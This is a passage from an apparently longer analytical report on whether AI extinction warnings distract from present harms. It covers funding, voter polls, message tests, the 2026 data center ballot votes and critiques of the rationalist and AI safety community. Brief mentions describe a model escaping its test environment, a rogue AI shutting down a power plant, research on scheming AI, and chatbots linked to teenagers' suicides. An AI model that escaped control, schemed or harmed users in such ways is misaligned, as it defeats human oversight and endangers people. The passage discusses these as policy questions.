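Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy that in 2022 placed a technology expert in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The funder clearly had a route to an important lawmaker, but Müller and Spielkamp don't identify a present harm that the Senate neglected as a result.

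All of this evidence is selected examples, and each side can find more. A better test would be to count bills, hearings and enforcement actions on each kind of harm over several years, then compare places where politicians talked a lot about extinction with places where they didn't. No such study seems to exist.

### Money and careers

Müller and Spielkamp, citing a 2023 overview, say that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Marcus estimates that "Doomers" had raised perhaps a billion dollars by 2026. Groups that work on present harms have received far less. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded.

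These grants were still larger per year than the ones Ford made in 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League's funding rose from about $110,000 a year to about $440,000, and that of Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. So Ford didn't immediately reduce its support for these groups after the most prominent extinction warnings of 2023. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and two recipients are too few to represent the whole field.

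The large gap in funding doesn't show that one cause took money from the other, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy also gave to global health, so without its concern about superintelligence, it might have spent the $336 million on bed nets rather than studies of hiring software. Competition is more likely within a fixed budget, such as a government's fund for AI research. Müller and Spielkamp mention Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists support, but they don't say what the public money would have funded instead.

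There is even less evidence on whether AI safety draws talent away from work on present harms. A student who takes a job in AI safety might otherwise have studied algorithmic bias, or might have gone into banking. Researchers could ask people in both fields what else they had considered, but nobody seems to have published such a survey.

### When the two concerns need different rules

People on the safety side often reply that both concerns support the same laws. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't distinguish sharply between catastrophic and other harms.

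Concerns about extinction and present harms lead to some of the same proposals. Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products do. A regulator with the power to demand this information could use it to look for bias or dangerous abilities.

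Both sides also include people who don't trust companies to regulate themselves. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that tech leaders promote their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation and trying to avoid liability under existing law. Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus also called for more regulation. Many people who fear extinction would vote for the same binding rules.

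Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction claim, concede that there may be some trade-offs between reducing present harms and reducing existential risk. Removing biased and abusive material from training data might make a chatbot fairer without helping to control a superintelligence. A law that applies only to the largest models might not cover a small program that wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments.

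Suppose a new regulator can afford 50 inspectors. It could send them to the few companies that build the most powerful models, to check whether the next model can escape its test environment, or to welfare offices, to check the AI used there. The more inspectors it sends to one, the fewer it has for the other. A campaigner who sincerely supports both kinds of inspection still has to tell the regulator how to divide the staff.

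Müller and Spielkamp think longtermists will always put extinction ahead of present harms, because even a 1 percent chance of it outweighs any present harm when multiplied by endless future generations. They therefore call the two perspectives "structurally at odds". The problem remains even if only living people count, since a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion of them equals 82 million expected deaths, far more than hiring software is likely to cause.

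But even someone who accepts this arithmetic need not send all 50 inspectors to the AI companies, because the first ten will probably find the most obvious dangers and the last ten may do more good elsewhere. Müller and Spielkamp would also object to trading rights against probabilities. In their view, if an algorithm wrongly denies someone benefits, that person is entitled to a remedy, whatever the chance of extinction.

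The likelihood of extinction also affects whether attention to it counts as a distraction. *Nature and the machines* criticizes Nature for failing to consider the consequences of being wrong about this likelihood. Moving some attention from deepfakes to extinction is sensible if AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but if the chance is negligible, attention to extinction is wasted even when it takes none from deepfakes. Better counts of articles, bills and grants could show how much attention moved, but people who disagree about the danger would still disagree about whether the shift was justified.

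## Why worry about extinction seldom becomes action

Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters. Jain reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These figures also show that people who expected AI to end humanity were barely more likely than everyone else to call it a top issue. Of the 27 percent who expected extinction, all but 2 percentage points came from people who didn't rank AI as a top issue, so about 7 percent of the believers ranked it (2 ÷ 27). The other 4 percent who ranked AI came from the 73 percent who didn't think extinction was likely, which is about 5 percent of that group (4 ÷ 73).

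The Argument rounded its figures, though, so the 2 percent remainder could actually be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent. At one extreme, about 4 percent of believers ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about 7 percent of everyone else. At the other, 11 percent of believers did, compared with about 4 percent of everyone else. Even in that case, nearly nine in ten believers cared more about at least two other issues.

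Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too harsh. It would cover a voter who ranked AI third, or one who expects AI to kill everyone in 2150 but is worried about this month's rent. Some worries about AI may also be recorded under other issues, since someone who fears losing her job to AI might tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) concludes that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, with AI giving a system already rigged for the elite a new tool to use against them. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes polling in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance than any other.

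Jain thinks the danger stays "theoretical" for people until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. There was a hint of this pattern in The Argument's poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where workers already have the most exposure to AI.

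### Ranking eighteen messages

If Jain is right, campaigners should do better with harms that people can already see. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes (children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk) to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

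The survey used best-worst scaling, which pollsters also call MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This is easier than ranking all 18, and it stops people from giving every message high marks, as they can when they rate messages one at a time. Each message appeared about three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in total.

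A simple way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as best, subtract how often they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Here is an invented example in which 100 people see the same four messages.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
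| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The scores add up to zero, as they always do when people see every message equally often, because each question produces one best and one worst choice.

In the real survey, messages about existential risk had the lowest score. People more often picked them, along with messages on inequality and mental health, as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children got similar scores, so that theme seems to work however it is worded, and it ranked second even among people without children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

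Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. In their detailed results, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health and extinction themes had only three messages each, so one badly chosen message could greatly lower a theme's average. The mental health average fell below zero only because of a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Another writer might have produced better messages about extinction.

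People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but even then they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace. A message about jobs can therefore lead people to take a course without leading them to help pass a law.

### Possible reasons

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction have failed to produce a mass movement. They concede that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any applies to AI.

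One reason worry about extinction seldom becomes action is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of our mortality make us anxious, so we push them away and cling to our existing view of the world. The supporting research covers subjects such as conversations with cancer patients and how thoughts of death affect people's responses to brands. On this theory, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get people's attention and then make them dismiss the warning.

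The message test gives some reason to doubt that fear of death keeps people away from the subject. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about inequality, which don't. Stories about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots have also drawn enormous interest. The theory might still hold, because those are other people's deaths, but fear of the subject can't be the whole explanation.

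Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who adds the first year's gain each time will expect it to be 11 times as large. AI that helps build better AI might improve this way, so the public could think the danger is much further off than it is. This could explain why many people don't believe the warnings. It explains The Argument's poll less well, because a quarter of voters there thought extinction was likely and ranked other issues higher, although some of them may have thought it was a long way off.

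The third explanation is that extinction has no connection to anyone's own experience. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, a finding called the self-reference effect. Almost any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues address an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion on nuclear weapons although nobody had experienced a full nuclear war. They point out that viewers were familiar with pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.

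This explanation fits the results best, because children and jobs are close to people's lives. But people can remember something without writing to a senator about it, and a simpler explanation, that many people don't think extinction is likely, fits about as well. In The Argument's poll, 73 percent of voters didn't say that extinction was likely. A message about something people don't expect to happen will usually be less effective than one about something they do expect. The test didn't measure how likely people thought each harm was, so it can't show whether extinction seemed too remote from their lives or they just didn't believe it would happen.

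People who are frightened of extinction may not know what to do about it. Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by frightening people, mostly in health campaigns. In a common account, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, often by not thinking about the threat. Frightening messages tend to persuade people in these studies, and they work better when they include a step that people believe they can take. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can call the number on the packet, but someone worried about superintelligence has no equivalent number to call.

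*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes a man who wouldn't tell a surveyor whether companies should develop superhuman AI because he thought his opinion made no difference. Even if 99 percent of people wanted no more AI, he said, rogue actors would build it anyway. A few others were worried about AI but opposed both treaties and politicians that would limit it, because they didn't trust other countries or politicians. A more frightening description of the danger wouldn't have helped with any of these people.

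The lack of a specific request may well be the best explanation for why people who expect extinction do nothing, but this is an inference. To test it, researchers could give such people the same warning with or without a specific request, such as a bill to support and a phone number to call, and then count the calls. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI.

### Coming last in a ranking

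Best-worst scaling measures how compelling people find each message relative to the others, so it can't establish what Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their test, that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". In the invented example, people could have preferred the message about jobs, and the extinction message could have scored −0.35, whether all 100 of them would have signed a petition after reading any one of the four messages or none would have. A campaigner also needs to know whether a message works better than saying nothing.

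People in the survey said what would move them, but they aren't always right about that. Nobody signed a petition or called a representative as part of the survey. To test whether a message leads people to act, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that read no message and something for people to sign.

An average can also hide the few people who matter most to a campaign. In the invented example, 10 of 100 people picked extinction as the most compelling message, and 40 picked jobs. If three of the 10 would volunteer their weekends and the 40 would only agree with the message, an organizer looking for volunteers would do better with extinction. The AI safety movement began with people like those three. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they and their readers were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggest that such people are unusual.

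Their own polling suggests who else might act. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes. Among the groups most worried about AI and most likely to take civic action were the "World Guardians", who are fairly affluent and progressive and tend to vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly secure in their jobs but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, so a message about losing their jobs might not move them. The message test broke down its results by traits such as age, sex and parenthood, so it doesn't show how these groups would have ranked the themes.

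The researchers also have a stake in the question. They want a public movement for regulating AI, and they work for organizations that try to influence the public or policymakers. They say logical analysis and leading experts support the argument about extinction, so if anything they had a reason to hope the warning would do well, which makes its low score a bit more credible. But they had argued that messages about extinction don't work before they presented the test as confirming it, and they wrote the messages it tested themselves.

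Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but even that peak was very low compared with searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. This is a sign that a single death can interest people in rules when years of warnings hadn't. The researchers accept, however, that search interest is volatile and doesn't necessarily predict lasting action.

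Research on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, found that people knew more, worried more and were more willing to reduce greenhouse gases after watching it. That is an encouraging precedent for warnings about large and distant threats, although it is easier to be willing to cut emissions than to cut them. The film also had an advantage over warnings about AI because viewers could start doing something themselves, such as driving less.

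### When people don't have to choose

Fears about AI taking over look stronger when people don't have to rank them against other fears. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has campaigned against letting the federal government block state AI laws. Voters said which of five situations should lead to major fines or penalties for an AI company.

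| What the AI did | Voters who wanted major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters supported penalties in the rogue AI case as strongly as in the case of the teenager's suicide, although the first sounds like science fiction and the second has been in the news. The student's bad homework advice, by far the most familiar of the five cases, drew the least support. When deciding what the law should punish, voters seem to care more about how serious a harm is than how close it is to their own lives. But the rogue AI case involved a power plant, which is far less serious than extinction, and agreeing that a company should be fined requires nothing of a voter.

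Toscano and Stone also showed voters quotations about AI without saying who wrote them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and create systems that reflect "a genuine reverence for life". Only 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man" and installs a rich and powerful elite. Even fewer agreed with optimistic statements: 38 percent agreed with Sam Altman on scientific progress, 35 percent with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, on cutting red tape, and 32 percent with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation.

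The Pope's statement was the more abstract of the two critical ones, and it beat Hawley's statement about workers by 16 points. That is evidence against the idea that concrete messages always win, though moral discernment is also harder to object to than an accusation like Hawley's. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction, so the test doesn't show how a warning about it would have done.

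In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supports AI safety laws, describes about five shifts of canvassing. Around 90 percent of the voters who stopped were willing to talk about AI for a whole conversation, which the volunteer had never experienced with any other issue in about 160 hours of canvassing. They accepted claims such as that humans "could lose control" of AI or that companies were going too fast. The volunteer avoided going further, believing that people "will just demotivate" if the conversation is about how everyone will die soon. The volunteer also doubted it would help much to tell voters that their vote reduces the chance of extinction by as much as four minutes of technical research would.

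One commenter doubted that these voters had understood the volunteer, since most people's dislike of AI is about what companies, governments and employers do with it, and "losing control" could mean that ordinary people have no say. The commenter compared them to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are worried about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The volunteer had meant "losing control" literally, but was satisfied that the phrase got people talking about safety laws.

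*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* asked people about "superhuman AI", defined as far smarter than any human at nearly everything. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion, only two wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. Answers were harder to interpret when the survey asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported limits on developing more powerful AI. Some people who said they hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they had lost track of the word "limits" by the end of the question. Others said less likely because they distrusted all politicians.

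Both reports come from people who want more action on AI risk and who judged the conversations themselves. They also spoke only with people willing to stop or open the door. Still, both reports and the penalties survey found that people are quite willing to consider a loss of control if somebody raises it. Most just don't seem to raise it themselves or rank it first.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

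In November 2026, many Americans did act on AI, or at least on the data centers that run it. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limiting development in 40 of the 41 local data center measures on the November 3 ballot. They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Voters had also favored limits in all four measures decided by August 11 (Ballotpedia, 2026).

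Ohio had 21 of the 41 ballot measures on data centers. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Conserve Ohio, a local movement that includes people from both parties, helped ten cities and villages put restrictions in their charters. All ten measures passed, several with about 70 percent of the vote or more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five of them.

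The complaints were about everyday things. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that people in rural Texas saw politicians closing their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

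The votes support the idea that near, concrete harms move people while extinction doesn't, but they also differ from warnings about extinction in other ways. A resident of Piqua had a ballot question, a known voting date, and officials whose names she could look up. Her vote was one of a few thousand, and if her side won, the city would have to act. She had an easy and effective step to take, which people who fear extinction lack. If Piqua had been able to vote on superintelligence, it might have voted against that too.

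Organizing, as well as framing, contributed a lot to the results. Mahoney describes them as part of a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually gets on the ballot only where enough people are already angry. Most ballots had no question about data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

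It's harder to tell how much the issue mattered to people voting for Congress. In an October NBC News poll, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue. In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but several major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Similarly, far more than the 6 percent in The Argument's poll might have called AI a major factor if the poll had asked about that.

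Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the 3 percent understates the issue, because voters' main objection to data centers is that they might raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the most common top concern in the same poll. But Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that nearly every candidate had turned against data centers by then, so opposing them no longer made anyone stand out. Or candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try the issue. Either way, a grievance that wins 70 percent in a village referendum doesn't necessarily work well in a campaign advertisement.

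### From local anger to rules against catastrophe

An advocate who cares mostly about extinction might reasonably campaign on jobs, children or electricity bills if the resulting laws also make catastrophe less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is possible. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which regulators could later use against larger dangers. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became a single cause called "the environment".

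They call this an analogy, not a prediction. Anger about suicides could instead lead to an age limit on chatbots, after which the public loses interest. They think campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends something similar when it moves from current problems to future catastrophes. None of this shows that people who join over a current harm will stay to campaign about future catastrophes.

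The data center votes are a useful early case because the anger did lead to rules. Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor of Texas after calling for a pause on new data centers. According to Stanciuc, the pause would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A company could comply with all of those laws and still train any model it liked in the building. If one town bans data centers, the next one may also be built in another town.

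Restrictions on data centers could still slow AI down if enough places adopt them. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to do so have about 45 percent of planned American capacity. People who want more time for safety research might welcome a slowdown, although companies could build elsewhere, and the delay would help only if people used it to do that research.

The alliance could also break up over what to ask for. The volunteer in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* thought completely stopping AI development would now cause a recession. If so, a worker who joined the campaign to protect her job would have good reason to oppose the ban her allies wanted most.

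## How unusual premises can make a group look fringe

Many of the people who first warned that AI could cause human extinction read the same internet forums, gave to the same causes and lived in the same few cities. When their warning reached a mass audience in September 2026, several writers responded by looking into the people behind it.

Two pieces began with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had quit Anthropic that month. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published in Talking Points Memo, the journalist Josh Marshall noted that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, reviewed the rationalists' history, including what he called abusive experiments and race science. He thought this history mattered because former members were now asking the public to trust them about AI.

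### From a strange idea to a strange reputation

An idea that most people find absurd will attract people who don't mind absurd ideas and probably hold others. Suppose 5 percent of the public will accept an argument's conclusion however strange it seems, and a fifth of them want their bodies frozen after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. If a group recruits only from that 5 percent, 20 percent of its members will want to be frozen, compared with about 2 percent of the whole public, although freezing bodies has nothing to do with AI.

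The members then grow close. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, coworkers and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. This is partly because the field was tiny and worked almost alone for nearly a decade. Working with people they know is also convenient. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

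People who mostly talk to each other also develop their own vocabulary. Rationalists label their essays with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure the writer is, and many people in AI safety ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. These terms save time among friends, but to a newcomer they can sound like the language of a sect. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics had been suspicious, as people are of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

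Many safety researchers also didn't publish in the journals and conferences where academics might have come to respect their work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. These answers are understandable from people who think they have only a few years. But much of their work appeared on LessWrong, next to posts about transhumanism (using technology to enhance humans), and Krueger says most academics dismissed the whole field as "very fringe" until quite recently.

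An outsider who can't evaluate an argument about superintelligence has to decide whether to believe the people making it, much as patients check a surgeon's qualifications instead of studying surgery. But judging AI safety this way makes everything else about the community relevant, including its members' love lives and its donors' conduct. Respectable people may then keep their distance, which makes the community odder.

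### Weirdness as a budget

In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people earn "idiosyncrasy credit" in a group by being useful and following its customs, and can later use that credit to break those customs. If an employee proposes on her first day that the company abolish meetings, her colleagues will dismiss the idea, though they may consider it if it comes from someone who has done good work there for ten years.

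Hollander tested the idea in an experiment published in 1960. Groups of students solved a series of problems with a man who was secretly working for him. The man gave good advice but broke the group's agreed rules. The groups followed his advice more when he had kept to the rules at first than when he broke them from the start.

The essayist Gwern credits the economist Robin Hanson with similarly advising contrarians to conform in most ways and pick a few battles. *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (Hurford, 2014) is the version effective altruists know best. In it, Peter Hurford argued that someone who asks friends to give half their income to Yudkowsky's institute, go vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed with any one of these requests. He suggested dressing conventionally and, where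 possible, campaigning for a normal policy that is almost as good as the strange one. He also suggested that effective altruism separate its causes, so that, for example, Yudkowsky's institute handles AI risk and the career advisers at 80,000 Hours say little about it.

Hurford didn't think his evidence was very strong. He relied on general findings in psychology, such as the halo effect, in which one trait affects how people judge everything else about a person. Hollander's experiment doesn't supply the missing evidence, because its participants worked together in a room. Yudkowsky has no shared history with a television viewer who sees him for two minutes, so he can't have earned any credit with them. The phrase "a set amount" is also misleading, since credit in Hollander's theory grows, and Hurford later agreed that people can earn points as well as spend them.

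Rethink's surveys measured how much people liked each cause, so they can't show whether one odd belief damages the credibility of another. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning about AI from the same speaker, and telling only one group that the speaker plans to be frozen after death. If that group trusted the warning less, Hurford would be right about at least this case.

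In the comments on Hurford's post, a critic named Ryan argued that strangeness can attract the most useful people, because early supporters of a radical idea tend to be independent thinkers, and many of them won't listen to anyone without unorthodox opinions. Hurford replied that he was thinking of ordinary members talking to their friends, who don't have a famous supporter's record of achievement.

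Another commenter had always been considered weird and had found comfort in thinking that being liked had nothing to do with their goals. After reading the advice about weirdness points, they felt that every odd thing they did was harming the movement and making the world worse. The commenter worried most about people whose appearance or neurological differences use up their "points" before they have said anything.

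### What a label adds

Lizka (2022), in *Against “longtermist” as an identity*, argued that people should avoid calling themselves "longtermists". Her first reason was that longtermism depends partly on factual claims, such as that the future will be big and that we can predictably improve it, and it's harder to give up a belief that has become part of who you are. Someone who concluded in 2012 that charity does the most good in poor countries wouldn't have called herself a "poor-country-ist", and could change her mind if the facts changed.

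Lizka's other reason was that labels bring "group-belief baggage". A person might care about future generations and worry most about engineered diseases, but once she calls herself a longtermist, she may drift into thinking AI is the biggest danger because other longtermists do. Lizka was writing about how members think, but outsiders who hear the label can make the same mistake by assuming the person holds every opinion that goes with it.

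Lizka offered an argument but no data. One reader objected that her argument would rule out almost any identity that involves beliefs, and she partly agreed. Another said that calling himself a rationalist kept him honest, because people could hold him to it. In May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, a third thought the movement should use the friendly name "Effective Altruism" with the public, because "longtermism" could sound alien and technocratic.

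Lizka's solution was to state the belief instead of the label, for example by saying "I don't want humanity to go extinct" and describing the work. This takes a few more words, but the listener learns what the speaker thinks and has less reason to guess at their other views.

### An outside study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher then at Princeton, and four colleagues studied AI safety roughly as an anthropologist might study a village. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how the field keeps itself going socially, intellectually and organizationally. They examined four parts of it:

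- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research papers
- prize competitions

They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its recruiting and research support each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the advice of people in the community and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. At every step, the people she relies on to tell her what is true are also her friends and the people who can help her find a job.

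Navaie points to the dense networks, shared jargon and reliance on personal trust that Ahmed and colleagues described, and to the danger that everyone ends up thinking alike. His pilot study offers a little evidence that outsiders seldom check the work, since none of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small, but the true share of papers that cite such a check is probably below about 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their own limitations, which would be unusual in a sect.

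Ahmed and colleagues provide good evidence that the community exists and that its parts reinforce one another. Their evidence that AI safety is unusually closed is weaker, because they deliberately left out other communities. Economists and string theorists also hire people they know and use jargon that outsiders don't understand. The four sites may also make the field look more uniform than it is, since a government engineer who works on chip security and never reads the forums would hardly appear in them.

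A tight community can still make mistakes its members don't notice. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with studies of ape language from 50 years ago, when researchers who wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. Most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI. The researchers who made the comparison take the danger seriously, which is why they want stricter evidence.

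### The TESCREAL thesis

Ahmed and colleagues published in a special issue of the journal First Monday. In their introduction to the issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) discusses the special issue. It also carried a much more hostile account of the people Ahmed and colleagues had written about, by Timnit Gebru, who had co-signed the reply to the pause letter, and the philosopher Émile Torres.

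Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly older movements that hoped technology would transform humans or spread intelligence through space. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the term dates from a series of articles on modern eugenics that Torres was editing.

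Their paper tries to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the values behind that goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. On this account, transhumanists kept the ambition but turned to technology to achieve it, and the later movements kept eugenicist ideas about IQ while hoping for a mind far more intelligent than any human. The paper also describes a religious pattern in which the same machine will bring either paradise or the apocalypse, so believers who fear the apocalypse rush to build it first to make sure it is good.

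Gebru and Torres argue that the people warning about AI and the people building it belong to one movement, and that the warnings help advertise the product. The two groups do overlap. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, traces ideas at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind back to the same internet subculture, which was discussing superintelligence on a mailing list by 2001.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One person it covers may want to ban superintelligence for generations while another is trying to build it by next year, so the label doesn't help predict what either will do. An idea's ancestry can be a reason to check it carefully, but it can't show that the idea is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which people still use despite its connection to him.

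A field's origins might still affect which problems its researchers notice. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro analyzed 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, only eight mentioned race, and none made it central. Silva and Oduro attribute this to the movement's roots. But they had a language model put each paper into a single category, and their definition of AI ethics included discrimination while their definition of AI safety didn't. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have counted as ethics even if safety researchers wrote it, which probably explains much of why so few safety papers mentioned race.

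### Charges of a cult

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, applies the word "cult" to the rationalists around Yudkowsky and argues that such people shouldn't make policy. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, admires much about the rationalists but thinks people who push reasoning too hard can end up in fantasy and mysticism. He wrote about the Zizians, a small offshoot that the authorities have linked to several killings.

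A few rationalist groups have done serious harm, but that doesn't make the wider movement a cult, which usually means a group that obeys a leader and punishes people who disagree or leave. Members regularly disagree in public. MacAskill published a review saying he found Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its arguments disappointing, and he and Alexander argued openly about whether to promote longtermism at all. But people who are free to argue on a forum can still find it hard to leave if their friends, partner and salary all come from the same circle.

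Gyges also claims that the field has worked for years to distance itself from this center, and that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for it. Researchers can't answer a charge like this, because they can be accused of belonging to the cult if they stay close to the rationalists and of helping to hide it if they move away.

### FTX

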